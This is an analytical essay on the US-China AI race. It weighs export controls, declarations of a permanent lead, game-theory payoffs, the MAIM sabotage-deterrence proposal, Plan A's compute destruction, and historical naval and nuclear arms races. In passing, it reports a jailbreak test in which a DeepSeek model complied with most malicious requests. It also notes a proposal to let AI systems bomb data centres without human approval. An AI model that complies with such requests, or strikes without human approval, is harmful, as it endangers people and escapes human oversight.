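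The controls may have strengthened China's drive for self-reliance, the reaction people mention most often, but they did not start it. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and its national chip fund years before the controls. Anthropic wants tighter controls, so it has a motive to play down any backlash, while Chinese state media have a motive to exaggerate it.

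In Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), Cai Cuihong, who studies American policy at Fudan University, takes a more careful view than either. She thinks pressure could force China to improve, but that this is "not automatic". She expects costs to rise first, then a push for substitutes, and a leap in capability only after a long time, if at all. If Chinese companies respond by duplicating one another's work or making poor substitutes, the pressure could even entrench the gap.

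American declarations may not have caused Beijing's rejection of a slowdown either. A country that is behind has reason to dislike a freeze, whatever the leading country says. The United States also hadn't officially offered a slowdown, since Trump opposed one too.

The November chip rule is the best evidence of a spiral, but the Chinese move was to get around earlier restrictions. American law restricted chip sales but not remote access, so Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips rented them in Southeast Asia. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models this way. Washington then wrote a rule with the stated purpose of stopping anyone from using data centres in third countries to avoid the earlier restrictions.

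### How a declaration could lock both sides in

Some critics fear that declaring that no rival may catch up makes a race harder to stop. An American president who has promised to stay ahead may struggle to sign any limit that lets China narrow the gap. Chinese leaders who believe him will expect America to use any agreement to keep them behind, so they will refuse limits and build as fast as they can. American officials can then cite that response as proof that China wants to overtake them.

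The domestic part of this argument looks weak because, as with other public threats, there is little sign that such statements constrain the leaders who make them. Sullivan expected Trump to keep the chip controls, which had begun in Trump's first term, and said in The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* that he was somewhat surprised when the administration "moved in the other direction". Trump also agreed with Xi to set up a channel for AI incidents in the same week that he promised to preserve the lead.

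Export controls are a weak commitment device for the same reason. A commitment device works by making it hard or impossible to change course, and a president can change these rules fairly easily. The Biden administration published its AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, nobody enforced it, and the Trump administration formally rescinded it in November 2026. This does help negotiators, because a government can offer to lift controls in exchange for concessions. But China would have to worry that America might bring them back after getting what it wanted.

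The part of the argument about the rival is more serious, and the RAND model shows how it could work. Abraham and colleagues do not apply their model to declarations, so this calculation is new and its numbers are illustrative. As before, the first country to reach AGI gets 100, a country that holds back while its rival races still has a 20% chance of winning, and racing by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by 26. The payoff for coming second, *B*, was 20. Suppose a country now believes the winner will use its lead to keep the loser down, so *B* falls to 5.

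| | *B* = 20 | *B* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 each | 52.5 each |
| One races alone | 58 to the racer, 10 to the other | 55 to the racer, −2 to the other |
| Both race | 34 each | 26.5 each |

The first column is the coordination game from the earlier example. The second has the same danger but a greater fear of losing. There, a country whose rival holds back does better to race, by 55 to 52.5, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. The gain from racing alone, 0.3 × (100 − *B*), rises from 24 to 28.5, which is more than the shared cost of 26. The game changes when *B* falls below about 13.3.

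Both countries will race even if only one of them lowers its estimate of what coming second is worth. If China expects a payoff of 5 from coming second while America still expects 20, China will race whatever America does, and America's best reply is to race too.

Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028 illustrates what a Chinese official might imagine when Americans talk about a lead. In that scenario, China does not get capabilities like those of America's newest models until 2029 or 2030, Chinese AI companies sell only to a narrow group of autocracies, and Washington has "significant leverage" over Beijing on trade as well as AI. Anthropic says it hopes for peaceful relations and does not want to harm the Chinese people, but the official could still fairly conclude that coming second would be bad for China.

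Leaders may also make such declarations just when a truce is most attractive. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, compare the contest to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. A runner who starts nine and a half miles ahead may reasonably run, but two runners who start level should agree to call the race off because each has a real chance of losing. On this logic, rivals have the most reason to agree to a truce when the gap is small, but a small gap also makes American politicians promise to win.

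### The case for a lead

People who want a lead are often just as afraid of a close race. Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the two countries were "neck and neck at every stage", nothing would stop either from pushing on, and it would be rational for both to do so. A lead gives the country in front time to work on safety. If China is three months behind, American companies can lose only three months before China draws level. If it is 18 months behind, they can spend a year on safety and still be ahead.

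Amodei calls for slower AI progress and tighter chip controls in the same essay. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he acknowledges that the size of their lead limits how far democratic countries can slow down by themselves. The two requests are therefore consistent, but he is asking China to accept that America's caution depends on China staying behind in AI.

It may also matter who is in front. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of last year. In an American government test using a common trick for getting round safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic also argues that if a Chinese company had been first to build a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the Communist Party could have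 used it to attack American infrastructure before anyone had time to fix the flaws it found. Someone who shares these worries could want an American lead even if it made a deal less likely.

The other arguments concern the deal itself. In Fearon's account of bargaining, the stronger side gets better terms, but both sides can still gain from an agreement. Anthropic thinks that talks on AI safety have the best prospects when America is far ahead. A laggard might also settle because it has little hope of winning. Suppose *B* is 5, but America's lead is so large that racing would raise China's chance of coming first by only 10 percentage points instead of 30. China would then gain 9.5 from racing and lose 26, so it would hold back as long as America did. The same is true of any increase below about 27 points.

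In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, the laggard keeps racing however far behind it is, because a racer can cause a catastrophe only by winning. A laggard with a tiny chance of winning therefore runs only a tiny risk of causing one. In RAND's model, a country that races always adds to the danger if its rival is holding back. RAND's assumption is better if a hurried project in second place could also cause a disaster, which seems plausible for systems that can already carry out cyberattacks.

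Klumpp and Hensing (2024), in *As Large of a Lead as Possible*, conclude that seeking technological supremacy is a reasonable way for the United States to protect its security, despite the drawbacks. They would prefer Washington to win its allies' voluntary cooperation. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities America should lead in, how long the lead has to last, and how China would react to an overwhelming one. Anyone who wants a lead in order to make peace should answer the last question, because a country that expects to fall behind permanently has the motive for preventive action that Fearon describes.

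### What the chip controls have done to China's progress

Both cases depend partly on whether the controls work. They have clearly made computing power scarce in China. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Executives at leading Chinese laboratories say the shortage is one of their main constraints. One said that supplying restricted American chips to China would make a "huge, really huge" difference.

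The controls have had much less effect on models. Cai says they "failed to prevent Chinese models from approaching the global frontier", although she adds that Kimi K3's developers admit it trails the best American models. Anthropic puts the American lead at "at least several months". After four years of trying to stay as far ahead as possible, the United States has a huge advantage in chips but apparently a rather small one in released models.

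Anthropic blames loopholes. Federal prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. On 8 September 2026 American agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others of extracting billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process, from American systems since at least late 2024. If loopholes are the main reason Chinese companies have kept up, the gap should widen in 2027 as the November rule takes effect. It won't widen much if they are keeping up mostly through their engineers' own skill. It is too early to tell, but a bigger American lead would also give Chinese companies more to copy, which is a reason to doubt that the gap will widen much.

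The evidence so far only modestly supports the claim that a lead provides extra time. A few months are useful for testing a model but are far less than the additional year or two that Amodei wants. It is also unclear whether America would use a longer lead to work on safety. American companies appeared to be comfortably ahead until early 2025, yet they did not slow down. Amodei reasonably replies that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI, so extra time then would have been wasted.

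The reply doesn't apply to the US government. Trump wants to keep the lead, which rules out using it up. Goldstein and Salib point out that if each step ahead is worth more than the last, the country in front has a growing reason to hurry. Anthropic's own scenario fits this pattern, since it describes a lead that keeps reinforcing itself.

The lead has not given America much bargaining power over AI either. China has leverage too, and in 2025 it responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need. Sullivan says Trump loosened chip policy to calm things down once China "really pushed back hard". The controls have not led Beijing to accept a limit on its AI development either. The lead may have been too small, as Anthropic would say, but it may also be that nobody has told China what it would get in return. A government that says its lead is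 not negotiable can hardly offer to trade away the controls that protect it.

The evidence doesn't support the strong version of the lock-in argument either, because Chinese officials have kept proposing talks after every American declaration. Two days after Trump said he wanted to keep the lead, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing that the two countries should "go ahead and build up" their dialogue on AI.

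If the model is right, a real lead discourages a laggard from racing by reducing its chance of winning, while a leader's promise to stay ahead forever encourages it to race by making defeat look worse. A country whose leaders talk of permanent dominance while its controls leak does little to discourage rivals and risks encouraging them to race. In the example, convincing China that second place was worth 14 instead of 5 would help, and America could try to do that without giving up its lead.

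## Can the threat of sabotage keep any side from seeking dominance?

A country that is behind in AI could try to catch up, accept second place, or threaten to sabotage the leader's project. In 2025 the Americans Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed a system of deterrence based on that threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, states should be deterred from seeking dominance through AI because they know their rivals would disable the project, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.

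MAIM relies on the threat of sabotaging a rival's AI before it is finished, rather than on retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) acknowledge in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that this is closer to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme than to mutual assured destruction, which the name recalls. In that Cold War standoff, neither superpower dared to attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

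MAIM is both a forecast that states will behave this way and a recommendation that they should make the standoff more stable. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives the forecast a chance of about 25% by multiplying three guesses: 70% that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone had superintelligence, 60% that China would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and 60% that America would back down rather than risk a world war. These are personal guesses that Delaney treats as largely independent, but they show that the forecast depends on all three conditions being met.

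### What the threat changes

In the RAND example with a shared cost of 10, a country got 60 if both held back and 74 if it raced alone. Suppose its rival has a probability *s* of stopping the racer, and a stopped racer gets the 60 it would have had if both held back, minus *k* for the damage. Racing alone is then worth 74(1 − *s*) + (60 − *k*)*s*. If *k* is 10, the threat deters racing once *s* is above about 58%.

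That standard is hard to meet, because the rival has to notice the bid, decide to act and succeed. If the chances of these three steps are 80%, 80% and 90%, *s* is just under 58% and the country still races.

The damage matters too. If *k* is only 2, *s* must exceed 87.5%, and if *k* is zero, no threat of sabotage will deter anyone. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised this problem in their critique of MAIM. They argue that a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or a rival destroys it, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protection, which leaves less for research, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. They doubt that any state would continue in the face of its rivals' response. The reply has merit, since wasted spending and angry rivals both increase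 *k*, but nobody knows whether they would increase it enough.

An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that deterrence cannot work at all here because states fear defeat more than catastrophe. They will therefore race even when the risk of catastrophe is high, as in Tan's model of the suicide region. This argument assumes that a state must either race or lose. But a state that could reliably stop its rival through sabotage could avoid defeat without building anything dangerous itself. The Lowy argument is therefore strongest if sabotage is unreliable.

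### Would rivals see the bid in time?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, warns that American analysts could make two opposite mistakes. They might see China stockpiling advanced chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service and think it was racing to build superintelligence. Or they might count chips carefully and miss a better algorithm. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which it had built with much less infrastructure than the leading American models needed.

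Arnold adds that the work is spread over many laboratories and that states afraid of sabotage have reason to hide their progress or lie about it. Spying makes the problem worse, because an agent who can watch a rival's project can often steal from it.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are right about the source, but MAIM can still make the dangers worse. A government that promises to attack on evidence of progress gives its rival another reason to conceal that progress, and then has to act on poorer information. The RAND critics feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". MAIM's advocates also want inspections and regular talks, which would reduce the risk of a mistake even without a threat. Hendrycks and Khoja argue, however, that states will not set these up unless something forces them to.

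Even good intelligence about a rival's AI program could come too late if progress is fast enough. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that once AI systems take over AI research, they might reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years. Delaney points out that MAIM requires progress at a moderate speed. If progress is too fast, China will not see it in time, and if it is too slow, America may never gain a decisive strategic advantage, so China will have no need to sabotage anything.

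### Would they know where the line is?

Hendrycks and Khoja name AI research that runs without people as a red line. They write that sabotage would clearly be justified if a rival had a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation on their own. They distinguish this from today's research, in which AI assists human engineers.

But a company can pass from one to the other in small steps, the usual difficulty with red lines on AI capability.

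Hendrycks and Khoja respond that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a destructive enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. Delaney gives the example of Russian jets near NATO airspace. Nobody has published exactly which actions would get a jet shot down, but the risk still restrains Russia.

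These examples are less helpful than they look, because Russia gives up little by keeping its jets away from NATO countries, while an AI company would give up a lot by staying well clear of automated research. The company will want to go as close to the limit as it safely can, so it needs to know where the limit is.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if talks fail to make the line clear, a small early attack can show a rival that it has crossed it. They also argue that MAIM works even if the victim cannot tell who attacked, because the risk of losing the project is enough to deter. But while an anonymous attack can deter by spoiling a training run, it can't make the line clear, because the victim won't know which limit it crossed or what would prevent the next attack.

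### Would sabotage work?

At present, the threat of sabotage would probably keep any side from seeking dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is poor, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. Fixing all this would take time and money that a company in a race would rather spend on research.

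However, the weakness may not last. Delaney mentions hardened underground sites and training spread over many locations. The RAND critics add that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could use it to block the attack.

Some RAND researchers think the United States should remove its vulnerability to sabotage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making America's AI industry resilient enough to deter conflict and keep progress going. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also favours dispersal and backups, along with formal promises by both countries not to attack each other's AI projects. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace held because neither side could gain by striking first. MAIM, he argues, would keep both sides permanently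 ready to strike first.

The two camps therefore give opposite advice. Supporters of MAIM want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill few people, and less than the strongest cybersecurity, so that a rival could use covert sabotage instead of missiles. Supporters of resilience want to harden everything, but Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a rival could see this as a drastic escalation.

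Much of this disagreement is about how superintelligence will arrive. Mazarr expects it to come gradually and unevenly, with advantages that take years to exploit. If he is right, no single month's progress will justify a war, and resilience is the safer policy. If one side could instead leap ahead, resilience would protect the project its rival fears most, giving the rival a strong motive to attack before the defences were finished.

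MAIM also depends on laboratories remaining vulnerable to sabotage by rival states, but a laboratory that Chinese intelligence can sabotage is probably one that criminals can rob. Governments and companies have good reasons to improve security that are unrelated to deterrence, so this vulnerability will probably shrink even if nobody decides to end it.

### What attacks on weapons programmes achieved

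In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq had bought from France. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer uses Iraqi sources to show that the attack had mixed results. Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme before the attack but started a secret one afterwards. Without the reactor, it had to take a slower and more difficult route to a bomb. The programme was grossly inefficient, but ten years later it was close to succeeding.

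According to Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam Hussein committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money, and by 1987 Iraq had begun work on turning fissile material into a weapon. The programme might have produced a bomb if an American-led coalition had not attacked the site again in the 1991 Gulf War. The political scientist Scott Silverstone calls this the preventive war paradox, in which a successful operation leaves the attacker less secure in the long run. There is also some doubt about how dangerous Osirak was, since it was poorly equipped to make plutonium for weapons.

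Stuxnet, a much quieter attack, used malicious software to damage roughly 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant in Natanz before security researchers discovered it in 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never officially admitted responsibility. It did not start a war, but Iran replaced the machines and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Many analysts regard attacks on the websites of American banks between 2011 and 2013 as retaliation, and American prosecutors later charged seven Iranians over them.

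The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* similarly concludes from the wider record that strikes may halt a programme for a time, but can also drive it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

AI projects are in some ways easier to sabotage than a nuclear weapons programme. Israel wanted to stop Iraq from ever having a bomb, but a country a few months behind in AI might need to delay its rival by only a few months to catch up. AI projects are also harder to hide. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large data centres.

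The differences that favour restraint are more serious. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, and Iraq was already fighting Iran in 1981 and could do little to retaliate against Israel, whereas the United States and China could each retaliate forcefully. The Iraqi case also suggests that attacking a weapons programme can make a state determined to pursue it. If China is not yet set on building superintelligence, as Rendall and colleagues believe, an American attack on its data centres might well change that.

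### Would the victim hit back?

Delaney expects a state to begin with cyberattacks, which rivals already carry out routinely, and to go further only if those fail. That would leave time to negotiate. A missile strike on a civilian AI project would be far outside accepted behaviour, and the victim might not see it as a limited act, because the same data centres support much of its economy and armed forces.

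Warnings might not help much. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" without following through, so Washington could think the next one was a bluff. Even a president who believed the warning might hesitate to comply for fear of looking weak, though he could say he was slowing down for safety reasons.

The RAND critics call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say the critics mistake self-defence for aggression. They argue that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one, and that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can itself count as an act of war.

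This has some force as a moral argument, but whether a threat deters depends on what its target believes. The White House openly seeks technological dominance and does not regard this as an attack on anyone. A Chinese official who applied Hendrycks and Khoja's standard loosely could find grounds for sabotage in published American policy, while most Americans would see that sabotage as an unprovoked attack on private companies. Each government would then believe it was defending itself, which would make it hard for either to stop first.

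### Would a state that holds back be safe?

Like any other threat, MAIM needs an assurance, in this case that a country that holds back will not be attacked anyway. In the example above, suppose that *s* is 70% and *k* is 10. Racing alone is then worth 57.2. Holding back is worth 60 if the rival never attacks by mistake, but an average of 60 − 10*r* if it does so with probability *r*. Once *r* is above 28%, racing is the better choice again. Poor intelligence therefore weakens deterrence in two ways, by letting some reckless projects escape sabotage and by exposing some cautious ones to it.

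A state that sabotages its rival's AI projects must also restrain its own. If China attacked American projects while speeding up its own, Delaney writes, America would probably escalate. But a government worried enough about superintelligence to risk sabotage should also be willing to limit its own AI in return for American limits. This is plausible if the government fears losing control of the technology. If it mainly fears an American victory, it may prefer to use the delay caused by sabotage to get ahead, and Washington would have trouble telling the two motives apart.

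Mazarr's proposed promise not to attack addresses the cautious state's fear, though he admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough. A narrower promise might be easier to believe. Each side would reserve the right to disrupt fully automated AI research but renounce all other attacks. Without some limit on attacks, a state has reason to expect the mutual sabotage that Root's model predicts.

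### Sabotage as the enforcement of a deal

The same threat could support an agreement both sides have accepted in advance. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, introduces "Plan A", a detailed scenario the group recommends but does not predict. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They declare where their AI chips are, open their research to each other and ban sudden bursts of automated AI development. If the deal collapses, each can destroy the other's new data centres. The group calls this mutually assured compute destruction. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes it as "a version of MAIM".

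Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a deal would need a provision as drastic as destroying new data centres because computing power would keep accumulating while the deal lasted. A country that was a year away from superintelligence when it signed in 2029 might be only a month away if the deal failed in 2033. Destroying the new data centres would bring both countries back towards where they started.

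Plan A offers two ways to do this. Chips could require a regular code from the rival country, which could turn them off by withholding it. Or each country could build its new data centres abroad, within the rival's reach. In the scenario, American ones go to Mongolia and Chinese ones to Canada, though Kokotajlo says any willing hosts would do. If a rival moved to seize a site, the site's operators would presumably destroy the chips themselves, so disabling them wouldn't require a missile strike on Virginia.

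This arrangement solves several of MAIM's problems. The two sides agree on the line, each can see most of what the other is doing, and an attack is less likely to kill people or hit the victim's own territory. A state that complies also has a written claim to be left alone.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* gives reasons to doubt that the threat would work when needed. In Plan A, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes a runaway burst of AI progress about five times faster. A burst that would have lasted a year before this growth would therefore last about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The other side would have to detect it and respond within that time.

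The side threatening sabotage would also have to be willing to carry it out. If America cheats and China responds by destroying American data centres, America will destroy China's. China starts with about half as much computing power as America. After the destruction it would have only a tenth as much, because both countries would be left with the older chips they keep in storage, and America has far more of those. America might also have copied its new models to safety by then. China would have ruined much of its own economy and made itself more likely to lose the race.

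Nuclear deterrence works because each side is afraid to strike, but Plan A depends on a state striking even though it knows the other will strike back. China would do this only if it was convinced that the American project endangered everybody, including China, and that destroying the data centres would stop it.

Kokotajlo wants the destruction to be so damaging to the government that orders it that neither side uses it as leverage in a quarrel over tariffs. But the greater the damage, the less likely a government is to go through with it when the other side cheats. Any red line has this weakness if enforcing it would hurt a government more than losing the dispute would. Forethought suggests handing the decision to highly reliable AI systems that could bomb data centres without human approval. That would prevent hesitation, but nobody would have a last chance to notice a false alarm before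 the attack.

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that data centres built to be vulnerable could invite seizure or an early attack. Missiles hidden in submarines let a country wait during a crisis, because they will still be there tomorrow. Waiting is riskier with a data centre in Mongolia, which might be gone by then.

The deal would also create a commitment problem by shifting power. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) expects China to accept partly because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. Forethought worries about this shift because China would nearly catch up in computing power and would learn America's best methods. An American president who expected the deal to fail eventually would have a reason to leave while America's lead was still large. The plan's writers estimate a 5% to 20% chance that anything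 like it will happen.

### A smaller threat may be more useful

Plan A's remote switches could allow a milder punishment than total destruction. A country that suspected cheating could in principle withhold the codes for one data centre for a week, then restore them when inspectors were satisfied. Its rival might do the same in return, but both would lose little, so the threat would be easier to believe. A quick response also makes cheating less attractive, as in RAND's repeated game. A mistake would waste a week of work instead of destroying most of an economy.

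Small punishments would not stop a government that believed it was days from a decisive strategic advantage, so they would work best well before that point. They also require each side to let the other operate its switches, and neither government has shown any sign of accepting that.

The threat of sabotage helps cooperation most if it applies to one activity that both sides have given up, if each can verify the other's compliance, and if both remain about equally vulnerable. It stops helping once either side sees sabotage as a way to get ahead, because compliance then offers no protection. It may also fail if only one country is about to make its AI projects safe from attack, because its rival might sabotage them while it still can.

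## What did earlier arms races do to the chances of agreement?

Governments vowed to stay ahead of their rivals long before AI existed, and some later signed arms limits with those same rivals. But Coe and Dalton (2023) note that attempts to limit arming comprehensively are rare, occurring only among the major powers between the two world wars and between the superpowers early in the Cold War. The famous successes are therefore few and untypical, and the failures are at least as useful for judging the chances of agreement.

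### Britain and Germany, 1898–1914

Britain's declared policy, the two-power standard, required the Royal Navy to be as strong as the next two navies combined. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran Germany's naval office, wanted two German capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) for every three British ones, according to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015). A fleet of that size would have a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea, and Tirpitz expected Britain to accept Germany as an equal world power rather than risk such a war.

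Laws of 1898 and 1900 set out Germany's naval building programme. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which made every older battleship obsolete. Sandhaus points out in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* that this wiped out Britain's existing lead. Germany raised its rate to three of the new ships a year in 1906 and four in 1908. Britain responded in 1909 with a huge building programme and new taxes. Germans feared a surprise attack on their fleet, and the British suspected that Germany was building faster than it admitted.

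In February 1912 Lord Haldane, the British war minister, went to Berlin to seek a deal. Germany wanted a political understanding first, in effect a British promise to stay neutral if Germany fought in Europe. Britain wanted to keep its naval superiority while spending less. The thesis *Anglo-German Relations Prior to the Great War* argues that no arms agreement was possible while each side held to its own naval doctrine. The invitation to talk may even have done harm. Röhl (2014), in *Doomed to failure*, writes that Kaiser Wilhelm took it as confirmation of his belief that London had changed its mind. If he thought German shipbuilding had caused the change, he had a reason to build more ships.

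A month later Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, told Parliament that Britain would build two capital ships for every one that Germany added to its programme. In the same speech he offered a "naval holiday", in which Britain would skip five ships if Germany skipped the three it planned for 1913. Like Amodei's essay on AI, the speech combined an offer to slow down with a declaration that the rival would not be allowed to catch up.

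Britain's threat to build two ships for every one Germany added should have made further German building pointless. By 1914 Britain had 45 dreadnoughts in service or under construction and Germany had 26, or 58% of the British number. Tirpitz's target ratio would have required 30. But if Germany had added four ships and Britain had replied with eight, Germany would have had 30 against 53, or 57%, slightly further from its target.

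Germany still refused. The Kaiser sent word that a holiday "would only be possible between allies", and privately called the speech arrogant, according to the historian John Maurer. Churchill repeated the offer twice in 1913. In February 1914 Tirpitz told a committee of the German parliament that he would reject even a formal proposal. A pause would have kept Germany in second place. Tirpitz also feared that it would idle the shipyards, causing unemployment, and encourage his opponents at home. The treasury wanted a smaller naval budget, and the Social Democrats had become the largest party.

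Historians disagree about how sincere Churchill was in proposing a naval holiday. 1914-1918-online treats all such talk after Haldane's visit as propaganda. Maurer thinks Churchill meant it, although he also needed to reassure Liberals who resented the cost of the navy. Either way, German leaders were sure, as the British ambassador put it, that he "has something up his sleeve". In *England and the German Fleet*, from his memoirs, Tirpitz (1920) blamed German diplomacy and British animosity for the rising tension.

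Britain's declaration helped persuade even Tirpitz, by the spring of 1914, that building more German ships would only help Churchill keep Britain ahead. Britain won the race but got neither an agreement nor a friendlier Germany. According to 1914-1918-online, the race did not cause the decision for war, but losing it added to the panic among German leaders about their country's place in the world, which helped produce the brinkmanship of July 1914.

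### The Washington treaty and Japan's exit

After the war the race resumed among the winners. The United States was building a navy meant to be second to none, and Japan was spending about a third of its government budget on its fleet. On 12 November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships, half of them still under construction. He then named the British and Japanese ships he wanted scrapped in return.

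Five powers signed a treaty the following February. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3, with 175,000 each for France and Italy. All five also agreed to start almost no new capital ships for ten years, a much longer holiday than Churchill had proposed.

Japan's naval staff had wanted 70% of the American tonnage, which it thought would be enough to defeat a fleet arriving from across the Pacific. Japan accepted 60% after the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. Without strong bases near Japan, the larger American fleet was much less dangerous. This assurance was useful because it limited the stronger side's capabilities, not just its stated intentions, and because Japan would have seen any new fortress long before it was ready. Hughes also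 knew how far he could push Japan, because American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's instructions to its negotiators.

Money also mattered. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, believed his country could not win a building race against the United States, and Congress was reluctant to pay for one. Both governments could therefore present the treaty as a saving.

The limits on capital ships lasted until the end of 1936. Competition moved to cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, covered cruisers too and held Japan to about 60% of American strength in heavy cruisers. Many Japanese officers found this humiliating. A nationalist shot Hamaguchi Osachi, the prime minister who had accepted the London treaty, and Hamaguchi died the next year. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required,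 and in 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the old limit allowed.

Japan was free to leave the treaty, and it left openly after power passed to people who wanted different things. The government of 1922 had considered the unequal ratio a good deal, but the officers who dominated policy 12 years later considered it an insult.

### The atomic monopoly, 1945–49

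The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from August 1945 to August 1949. President Truman called the weapon a "sacred trust" and said America would share its secrets only under safeguards. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its own bombs once the system was working.

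Five days later, the Soviet Union's Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order: ban the bomb, destroy all existing stocks within three months, then work out controls.

This was a commitment problem about who should go first. The American plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its research while the United States still had the bomb, whereas the Soviet plan required the United States to disarm before anyone could check that Soviet research had stopped. The UN's atomic commission endorsed the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. A different sequence might not have led to agreement either. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and it is hard to see what would have persuaded him to stop.

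Some Americans proposed preventive action instead. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote that a ruthlessly realistic America would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to build atomic weapons. Truman never adopted the idea. The United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in reply. Acting just before the balance shifted also required knowing when it would shift, and American intelligence misjudged the date. In July 1949 it considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the first Soviet test came the next month.

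### The strike on China that never came

In January 1963 President Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy told the head of the CIA that the president thought a nuclear-armed China would be "intolerable". *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson 2000) uses declassified documents to reconstruct what followed. The red line was private, so Kennedy could have dropped it without facing public backlash for backing down.

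American hostility helped create the Chinese nuclear programme that the United States later wanted to stop. Mao Zedong authorised a full effort to build a bomb in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands near Taiwan. A second crisis in 1958 and the arrival of American nuclear weapons on Taiwan convinced him that he had been right.

In April 1963 the American military chiefs sent the Pentagon's civilian leaders a list of ways to make China accept a ban on nuclear tests. They ranged from propaganda and blockade to air raids and a small nuclear weapon. But the covering memo warned of retaliation and escalation. It called open force "unrealistic", partly because China might sign under pressure and then break its word, a commitment problem that coercion would not have solved.

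In July 1963 Kennedy, hoping for Moscow's help, told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested, and predicted that China would become "more restrained" once it had the bomb. In September Kennedy discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader. Kennedy wondered whether 300 to 500 men could be flown to sites as remote as Baotou without being shot down.

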